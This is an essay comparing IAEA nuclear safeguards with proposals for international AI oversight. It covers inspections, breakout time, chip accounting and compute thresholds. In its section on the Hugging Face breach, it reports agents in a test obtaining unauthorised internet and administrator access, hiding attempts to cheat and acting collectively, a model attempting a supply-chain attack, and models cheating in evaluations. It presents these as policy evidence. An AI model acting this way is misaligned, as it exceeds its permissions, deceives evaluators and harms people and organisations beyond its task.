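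Safeguards are cheap by government standards. They cost the IAEA's regular budget roughly €160 million a year, and some members give more voluntarily. As of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

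If inspectors find something wrong, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. If it finds a breach, the statute requires it to report this to the UN Security Council. The Board itself can cut off technical help but cannot order sanctions.

### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Inspections can fail because inspectors miss a violation or because governments do too little about one that inspectors find. The IAEA's worst failure of detection was in Iraq, which had joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The programme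 came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council authorised inspectors to search anywhere. They then dismantled it. Enforcement worked unusually well because Iraq had just lost a war and none of the Council's five permanent members protected it.

The agency's later work in Iraq was much better but made less difference. In March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own search afterwards confirmed he was right.

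North Korea is the clearest case of failed enforcement. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the plant and found evidence of several operations, which implied that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors into two sites that might have shown whether it did, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. An agreement with the United States froze the known plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, when the agreement collapsed over American accusations of secret enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test, more than thirteen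 years after the Board's first report.

Both kinds of failure occurred in Syria. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour that IAEA inspectors had not known about. The United States later said it was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Syria allowed inspectors to visit the site once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The Board found Syria in breach in 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action because Russia and China were opposed. Despite diplomatic pressure, the case did not begin to move until President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2026 the new government and the IAEA agreed on practical steps to settle the remaining questions, according to Syria's state news agency (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

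These famous cases make the agency's record look worse than it is because they leave out the countries that considered building a bomb and decided they would be caught. Such countries are hard to count, since states also go without nuclear weapons because of cost, alliances or lack of interest. South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a government cooperates. It dismantled six bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed them in 1993. The IAEA then checked its production records and confirmed that South Africa could account for the material.

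### Iran

Iran carried out undeclared nuclear work for about two decades. An exile group exposed an enrichment plant in 2002, and inspectors then uncovered much of the rest. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the deal Iran limited its enrichment and accepted unusually thorough inspections. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States still withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

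The next dispute concerned traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The IAEA's May 2025 assessment presented clear evidence of violations but found no evidence of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on*. Iran was also openly enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typically used in weapons. When the Board censured it in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of the 60 per cent material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

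On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against the country in nearly two decades. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the attacks, and inspectors had physically verified all but 8 kilograms. This contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Until the bombing, detection was working well for declared material. The inspectors then left for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

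Inspectors have had only intermittent access since. Under an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025, they returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board that November (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against the country. A second American and Israeli attack, on 28 February 2026, stopped all inspections again. In June Grossi said that an interim accord between Iran and the United States gave inspectors access, days after Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit them, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). Inspectors have been to the Bushehr power station, which uses Russian fuel, but not to the bombed sites. Grossi told the Board in November that Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter,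 according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026).

The IAEA therefore does not know where the 60 per cent uranium is, although its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit for the first time on the day the war began. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA answers that Iran's obligations remain in force under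 any circumstances.

Governments have also been slow to use the formal procedure. When the Board found Iran in breach in 2025, it delayed reporting the breach to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course. A year later it still had not reported it, as the United States, Britain, France and Germany acknowledged in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The problem in Iran was at first detection and, after 2002, mainly enforcement. Since June 2025 the failure of enforcement has made detection a problem again, because inspectors depend on a state's consent and cannot keep detecting anything once the state refuses them.

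After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran also wrote to the IAEA to complain about the confidentiality of inspection data. A government that expects an attack may fear that an inspector's list of sites will be used to choose targets. An AI inspectorate that knew the location and security arrangements of the largest data centres would have to overcome the same suspicion.

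### What Wasil and Brundage conclude for AI

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Akash Wasil (2024), a researcher on AI and national security, draws on Iran and on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW can demand an inspection at 12 hours' notice, which gives it stronger powers on paper than the IAEA usually has. It still depends on the great powers for enforcement. After it found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia's support for Syria prevented tougher measures in the Security Council. According to Wasil, inspectors supply facts that governments need and could not easily get otherwise, but the response depends on the major powers, any of which can change its mind, as the United States did over the Iran deal.

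Wasil also thinks it unrealistic to expect countries to comply forever. He suggests that an AI agreement should aim to gain time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, in which a joint international laboratory could learn how to build superintelligent systems safely. The nuclear cases suggest that even ten years is optimistic for a deal between adversaries. The freeze in North Korea lasted eight years, and the United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three years after it took effect. The NPT has lasted more than fifty years, but most of its members had no strong wish for a bomb.

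Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran. He likes the idea of such an agency, which he thinks would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral expertise. But he argues that the IAEA largely had comparable access and such a reputation in Iran, and that these did not prevent a war. He may overstate how widely people trusted the agency. Iran accused Grossi of partiality after the finding of June 2025, as Alvira (2026) notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. Still, the dispute was mostly about what to do, and better measurements would not have settled it.

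Brundage also points out that inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, a question on which the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed. He calls this the last mile problem and expects it in AI too. An agency might track the ten largest data centres, but tracking the top thousand would be much harder, and it might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research.

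He also borrows the idea of breakout time, the time a country needs to produce a weapon once it decides to. Inspection helps only if

breakout time > time to detect + time to agree on a response + time to carry it out

The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon. That would give monthly inspections plenty of time to detect a change, but agreeing on a response is harder. The concerns behind the Board's finding of June 2025 had been outstanding for more than six years. For AI, Brundage thinks breakout could conceivably take hours or even seconds for some specific changes, though he allows that the most dangerous activities might take months. If he is right about the fast cases, a response that begins with a meeting of governments would come too late, so the parties would have to agree on automatic responses in advance. He suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing,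 which would speed up detection but wouldn't help the parties agree any faster.

### Whether the comparison needs a close likeness

Most of the studies in Hatz's review that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits. Many share the doubts of Stewart, Afina and Lewis about monitoring software and agreeing on the danger, and add that AI changes faster than institutions do and that private companies lead the field. Hatz accepts these differences but mainly argues that researchers can learn from the comparison despite them, because many use it to borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, learn from its failures and get a hearing for radical ideas by citing its history, rather than to find an institution to copy. Röhrlich considers it too simple to suppose that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded governments to stop the spread of the bomb. The first international nuclear authority was not set up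 until more than a decade after the war, and several people involved thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading anyway.

The claim holds up best for concepts. Breakout time is a useful concept for AI even if the number of days turns out to be completely different, and that difference is the most interesting part of the result. Hatz gives another example, a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of nuclear arms races and patent races. In their model, safety work can increase the total risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

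The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if the cause of its failure is also present in AI. If the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have preserved an American lead, a similar lead in AI makes the warning relevant. If the cause was Stalin's particular distrust of foreign inspectors, the lesson is much weaker. The comparison therefore requires a political similarity, even if the technologies differ. Hatz adds that finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but it is a low standard for a useful comparison. One could also learn that fishing quotas would not work for AI, and would do so mostly by studying AI.

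Serious people once proposed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, which makes it easier to propose one for AI. But nobody has ever tried such a monopoly, so the earlier proposal is not evidence that one would work.

Hatz's method also limits what she can show. She included only studies that use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history, so nearly everyone in her sample will have found the comparison useful for something. She classifies how they used it but does not test whether nuclear history led to better advice than aviation or finance would have.

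People drafting an AI treaty need a closer match between AI and nuclear material than people looking for ideas do. To copy the IAEA's monthly check, they would need a stock of something that inspectors can count, that stays in place for a month, and that a developer cannot do without. Plutonium meets all three conditions. Computer chips may meet some of them, but someone can copy the file containing a model's weights in minutes and leave the original in place.

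## The argument that AI is a toolkit and not a hazardous material

Many critics of an "IAEA for AI" think it is a mistake to look for something to count in the first place. In their view AI has more in common with statistics or electric motors than with plutonium, so governments should regulate what people do with it and leave the methods alone. Different critics supply different parts of the argument, which fit together like this:

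1. AI is a family of general methods with uses in almost every kind of work.
2. Whether these methods do harm depends mainly on how people use them.
3. AI has no scarce and detectable ingredient, as nuclear weapons have in plutonium and enriched uranium.
4. An inspectorate needs a definite object to inspect.
5. Existing law already covers most harmful uses.

On this view, rules should apply to uses of AI, and the authorities that already regulate medicine, banking or employment should enforce them.

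### Who holds which premise

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, comes closest to the full argument. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways: it has far more uses, it lacks an "excludable" input (one that its owners can keep from everyone else), and its strategic value rises gradually. A somewhat better model brings only a somewhat larger advantage, whereas even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. They add that national policies and international institutions already govern almost every field where AI might be used, from bank loans to weapons testing. They favor updating those policies and institutions, and cite the FDA, ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union among the examples to follow.

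Afina and Lewis's main argument is that AI has no equivalent of the material needed for a nuclear bomb. Bomb materials have unique signatures, so inspectors can uncover secret nuclear work from tiny traces. Afina and Lewis consider AI too intangible for such checks, especially as open-source versions spread. Stewart also objected that AI is digital and hard to detect.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) focus on how AI is used, and write that no "mode" of an AI system separates the peaceful from the harmful. But they argue that AI does have a physical ingredient, because developers need advanced chips to train and run the best models.

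In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) reject "AI" as a single category and call it a marketing term. They work for two American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America. They say people use the term for things as different as spam filters, number-plate readers, chatbots, face recognition and programs that decide who gets public benefits. They argue that lawmakers should instead name a particular technology, setting or harm, just as children's bicycles and airliners have different rules even though both are vehicles.

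Williams and Winters are arguing against companies that treat every bill about a particular product as a vote on technological progress, not against proposals for nuclear-style inspectors. They also deny that existing law is enough. They want legislators to make developers test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them, to punish people who make sexual deepfakes without consent, and to bar chatbots from practising therapy. Someone can therefore regard AI as a toolkit and still want a good deal of new regulation, including rules that apply before a product is sold.

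### Grossi's doubts

Rafael Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency that others want to copy, is sceptical too. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an interview with him on 7 July 2026, the day after a UN dialogue on AI governance opened in Geneva. He said he was "not a great believer in what some call the governance of AI", according to the English version in NAMPA's *IAEA Chief Grossi Opposes Global Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening with algorithms in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put all of that in a bag and pretend to govern it.

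The headline makes Grossi sound more hostile than he was. In the longer Russian text from RIA Novosti, he also asked for a practical approach based on some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. He said he was generally optimistic about AI.

Grossi objected to governing every algorithm in the world, which few supporters of an agency want to do. OpenAI's 2023 plan, for example, covered only systems above a high threshold. The common criteria and minimum guarantees that Grossi suggested for the leading companies would be a modest step in the same direction, but he did not say who would check the guarantees. The comparison with Rosatom suggests cooperation more than inspection, because Russia is one of the five nuclear powers that let the IAEA into only selected facilities.

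His opinion deserves attention because he knows how hard it is to get access for inspectors, but he gave it in a few sentences, without a detailed argument. He also had a political interest in the subject. Dialogue Earth reported that Argentina had nominated him to succeed Guterres. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, can veto any candidate. Nothing in the interview shows that this affected his answer.

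### Peaceful uses do not rule out inspection

Nuclear technology also has many uses, including treating cancer, sterilising syringes and generating electricity. Horowitz and Kahn reply that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and that the bomb is still the application that matters most in world politics. AI is certainly the more general technology. But the IAEA's safeguards cover only a few materials, which do not include the radioactive cobalt used in hospitals. Governments can therefore have reason to track specific things within a field that has thousands of harmless uses.

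Klyman and Piliero make the better objection that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor plutonium extracted from its spent fuel. They go too far in saying that producing these materials has no peaceful purpose, since France has extracted plutonium for civilian reactor fuel for decades and many research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. Röhrlich's history shows that governments had to negotiate where the line was. Still, an inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and there is no comparable measurement for distinguishing an AI model used to design drugs from one used to design poisons.

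Developers can separate some dangerous abilities from useful ones. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a study of open-weight models that work with proteins. It found that developers could selectively reduce such models' dangerous abilities by filtering their training data. But fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, might undo this protection. Klyman and Piliero similarly point out that fine-tuning can cheaply remove the restrictions companies put on chatbots. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material is much harder because it requires an industrial plant.

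### A frontier model is a particular product

The claim that AI is a family of methods is true of AI as a whole, but each frontier model is a particular product with a known maker, a release date and a file of weights. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, and take this as evidence that control would be difficult. Because private companies build most of the models, a government cannot limit the technology just by restraining itself. But 53 models a year is not many for an inspectorate, and only some of them would have counted as frontier models. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks in 2025.

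Keeping the ability in so few hands is harder. In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on tasks related to cyberattacks. The open-weight models did about as well as frontier models from four to seven months earlier, whereas through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, a model as skilled as GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. The gap may not hold, since AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in frontier models' abilities.

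Horowitz and Kahn anticipated this problem. They argue that controlling a few companies will not control the uses that matter if free models that are slightly behind are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. They are right about abilities that are already widespread. But when an ability is new and dangerous, controlling a few companies might give defenders some months to repair their systems, and longer if governments also restricted the publication of model weights.

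### Abilities that are dangerous before anyone chooses a use

The second premise, that harm depends mainly on use, fits a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it. It fits less well if a product has a dangerous skill that its maker did not plan. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks models increasingly learn to attack networks this way, as a by-product of general improvement in programming and in working without supervision.

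AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. One range imitates a small, weakly defended company, and taking it over requires 32 steps. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

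AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table uses the figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
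| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides running known hacking tools, the newer models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The test conditions helped them. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The tests therefore measure what someone with stolen weights or a way around the safeguards could do against an organisation whose security staff were not watching.

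AISI said that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The customer's purpose is not part of the definition, so OpenAI already classifies its products partly by hazard.

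The results also complicate the claim that the value of AI rises only gradually. On the April range, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, a moderate improvement on the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But an attacker who completes only some of the steps may gain nothing, and of the models AISI had tested by then, only Mythos Preview had reached the end. A gradual gain in ability can therefore produce a sudden change in what an attacker can achieve.

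A defender of the toolkit argument can answer that a model on a server hurts nobody until someone decides to attack, but the same is true of plutonium in a vault. Governments control who may hold plutonium because a holder with bad intentions would need only a few further steps, which would be hard to stop in time. Horowitz and Kahn point out that more physics doctorates also make it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train, can be in only one place, and may refuse to help. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra could run many copies at once, and 100 successful attacks would cost less than $17,000 at AISI's median price.

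How people use the skill still matters a great deal. Security staff look for weaknesses to repair them, and AISI's engineers have used frontier models to search its research platform for configuration errors. A ban on the skill would also deprive defenders of it. The tests are a better argument for controlling who gets access and on what terms, as governments do with plutonium, than for a ban.

### The breach of Hugging Face

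The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the toolkit argument because, as far as anyone has reported, no person decided to use AI for it. The UN's scientific panel on AI examined the case in its first thematic brief. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the breach took place between May and July, during a test OpenAI had started. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, obtained internet and administrator access without permission, and hid their attempts to cheat. Some gave up their own runs to benefit the group. Their activity also reached one of OpenAI's research clusters.

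Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if three things coincided: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. People who decide how to use a system have some influence over its goal and surroundings, but here the chosen use was a test. Laws against hacking usually apply to a person who meant to break in. Rules for hospitals or banks take effect when a hospital or bank adopts a product, but these agents were still with their developer.

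The case gives less support to an international inspectorate than it may seem, because the panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been lacking, and a national regulator or an insurer could require that. Its members were less sure that ordinary precautions would be enough in future, since agents that understand a safeguard may plan around it. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said that practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity might not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

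During a routine test at AISI, agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October AISI examined why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that others will install. Because a government laboratory that specialises in dangerous AI also failed to contain its agents, one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which means earlier systems could already do this kind of damage.

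### What inspectors would examine

The third and fourth premises concern inspectors. Afina and Lewis are right that the IAEA's laboratories would have nothing to analyse, because a copy of a model's weights leaves no trace in a soil sample. Inspectors might count chips instead, but that is a separate technical question. They could also test the model, as AISI does, if the developer gives them access.

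Two laboratories that weigh the same plutonium should get nearly the same result, but two that test the same AI model may not unless they agree on the compute budget, the tools and what counts as cheating. AISI has found that agents do better, and solve harder tasks, when they can use more compute, so a model might exceed a treaty's danger threshold on a large budget and stay below it on a small one. AISI has also found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. There is still something to measure, and governments could settle some of these difficulties in advance.

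Inspectors can also examine things other than materials. ICAO audits national aviation authorities, and the FDA reviews clinical trials and visits factories. Horowitz and Kahn recommend both as models for AI, so their argument undermines the case for an agency that counts material, but not for one that checks whether governments supervise developers properly. Under Grossi's minimum guarantees, inspectors would similarly check companies.

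### Three systems

The argument is easier to judge with a particular product in mind, such as a hiring filter, which ranks job applications so that a recruiter reads only the best. Williams and Winters mention Workday's résumé scanner. The same methods can rank songs or emails, uses that nobody would call hazardous. The harm comes when an employer uses a filter that turns people down because of their sex or race. It falls on applicants in a particular labour market, usually one with discrimination law, and an inspector can often measure it without examining the program. If the filter accepts 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, women succeed at 70 per cent of the men's rate. Guidelines that American regulators adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign.

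International inspectors would add almost nothing to the regulation of software that screens job applicants. It is less clear whether existing law is enough, because a rejected applicant may not know that a program was involved, and a faulty program can repeat one mistake at hundreds of employers. Williams and Winters therefore want developers to test this software before selling it. Their rule would apply to the product itself, but only if it is made for screening applicants.

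The setting also makes a large difference for a program that marks possible tumours on medical scans. Such a program might spot 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flag 10 per cent of healthy people. In a screening programme where 10 people in 1,000 have cancer, it would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, so only about 8 per cent of its warnings would be correct. In a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients have cancer, the same program would flag 270 of them and 70 healthy people, so about 79 per cent of its warnings would be correct. It would also do far more harm in a hospital that sends every flagged patient straight to surgery than in one where a doctor checks each scan.

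This example supports relying on existing institutions such as the FDA, although the FDA does more than regulate use. It can require evidence about a medical device before anyone sells it, and it judges that evidence against the manufacturer's stated purpose. This works because an image reader has a stated purpose, such as finding tumours in chest scans, and a regulator can test whether it is safe and accurate for that purpose.

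A frontier model that is skilled at attacking networks has no single purpose. The list by Williams and Winters has separate entries for chatbots, agents, transcription tools and hiring systems, and one general model can do much of the work of all of them. A regulator who sorts systems by use would have to list it under nearly every heading, and the attacks might still not appear under any, because no company sells them as a service. Most countries have laws against hacking, but the police have to find the attacker, who may be abroad, after the damage is done. Rules that reduce the danger beforehand have to apply to the model and its developer. They would cover how well the company guards the weights, who may use the model without its safeguards, and what the company must test before release. A national government could impose all of these rules on companies in its territory, but it would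 need other governments' help with models that foreign companies make.

The toolkit argument is therefore sound for the hiring filter, mostly sound for the image reader, and weak for the frontier model. Its defenders go wrong when they apply a claim about AI in general to every AI system. Horowitz and Kahn write of AI that "It's not a weapon at all", which is true of the field, but we can't infer from it what a particular model can do. Opponents of the argument make the opposite mistake, as A-Baki does when she says that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons. That comparison might suit a handful of models, but it doesn't suit hiring filters.

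Rules on how AI is used can also be international. Klyman and Piliero want governments to agree on how they will behave, since they cannot keep the technology from each other. They cite the pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal companies' secrets by hacking, and suggest a similar pledge on AI influence operations. The precedent is not very encouraging, because American officials accused China of breaking the pledge within a few years.

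The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a rule on uses with inspection of particular materials. Chemistry is at least as general as AI, and nobody inspects all of it. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, and it lists certain chemicals that states must declare and let inspectors check. Chlorine is on none of the lists because industry uses it in enormous quantities, but a state that fills a bomb with it still breaks the treaty.

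## Whether computing hardware could be inspected as uranium is

The Chemical Weapons Convention can list particular chemicals because chemists know which ones a weapon-maker needs. For AI, supporters of inspection propose monitoring the specialised chips on which developers train and run frontier models. Inspectors can count these chips, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them.

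TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which are hard to hide.

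Belfield would use this concentration to introduce inspection in stages. His proposed International AI Agency would first test frontier models and draw up safeguards, and later try out audits of data centres. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a shared registry, and auditors would track chips from owner to owner and make random checks. In one such check, the auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the company's work. Belfield also names developments that would weaken the case for his plan, including much more efficient algorithms and better ways of training one model across many sites. Both have since become serious concerns.

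### Which of the IAEA's methods carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools, without arguing for or against an IAEA for AI. She discusses three in detail. The first is a database that collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day for analysts to sort. She rates the feasibility of an AI version as high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, since AI companies already publish documents on the abilities and risks of their new models but could stop at any time. She gives compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre a low rating.

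In these ratings, the tools that would prove more generally score lower. The hardware list is the closest to the IAEA's accounting for uranium, and it scores badly because no organisation has the power to demand it, not because chips are hard to list.

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would create that power. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, who fear that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general models, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000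 in 2025. The declaration would give the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Members would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Declarations of this kind carry over from nuclear safeguards with little change.

Accounting carries over only in part. Counting chips is easier than weighing plutonium, because a data centre that had 32,000 chips, received 2,000 and scrapped 500 should have exactly 33,500. But if someone diverts plutonium, it is missing at the next stocktaking, whereas a chip that has spent three months on a forbidden training run is still in its rack. Inspectors would have to account for the chips' work as well:

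unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − declared work − idle time

Suppose a company has 320,000 chips, each of which can sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. In 90 days the chips can perform about 10^27 FLOP. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would use a tenth of that, so auditors would notice it if they could check the declared work to within a few per cent. They might check it by rerunning samples of the work and comparing the results.

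The IAEA seals a container when nothing is supposed to happen inside. Seals would work equally well on chips that are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors cut the power, and keep checking that it stays off, where other methods give too little assurance. The owner would then lose the income from the chips. On working chips, a seal can show only that nobody has opened the equipment.

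Inspectors could visit data centres as they visit nuclear plants, but monthly visits would be too rare, because the company with 320,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in nine days if it used them all. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous access at first. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site before it began.

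The draft is weaker on surprise visits to undeclared sites. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), these visits would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could apparently block a visit to its own territory. The draft partly compensates by relying on each country's intelligence services.

Remote monitoring might eventually work better for chips than for uranium, because engineers can design chips that report on themselves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments require new chips to prove their location in order to function. But the owner has the chip and may tamper with it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms robust enough to use against a capable state that feared being caught, and they knew of no significant progress in the year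 after that estimate. In August 2026 Barnett still thought the work needed to get beyond prototypes. Until it does, inspectors would have to rely on cameras, electricity meters and measurements of network traffic.

Inspectors of computing hardware would have no equivalent of the IAEA's environmental samples, which can reveal past nuclear work, because a data centre that has trained a model and deleted its logs looks like any other.

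### A threshold that moves

No physical quantity determines how much compute is dangerous. Treaty drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten found four draft agreements that name a limit. One, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

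Even a well-chosen limit would go out of date. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed. The run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A developer needs roughly 32,000 chips to finish training in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. But better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed for the same ability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it will be a ninth as large after two years, and about 3,600 chips will be enough to finish in the same time.

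A common estimate is threefold a year. Scher and colleagues use it, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches about the same figure from the falling price of running open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, rising to ninefold for frontier models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the example. Its last column shows when 16 chips, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could do the job in 90 days.

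| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 8,000 | 11 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3,600 | 7 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 890 | 4 |
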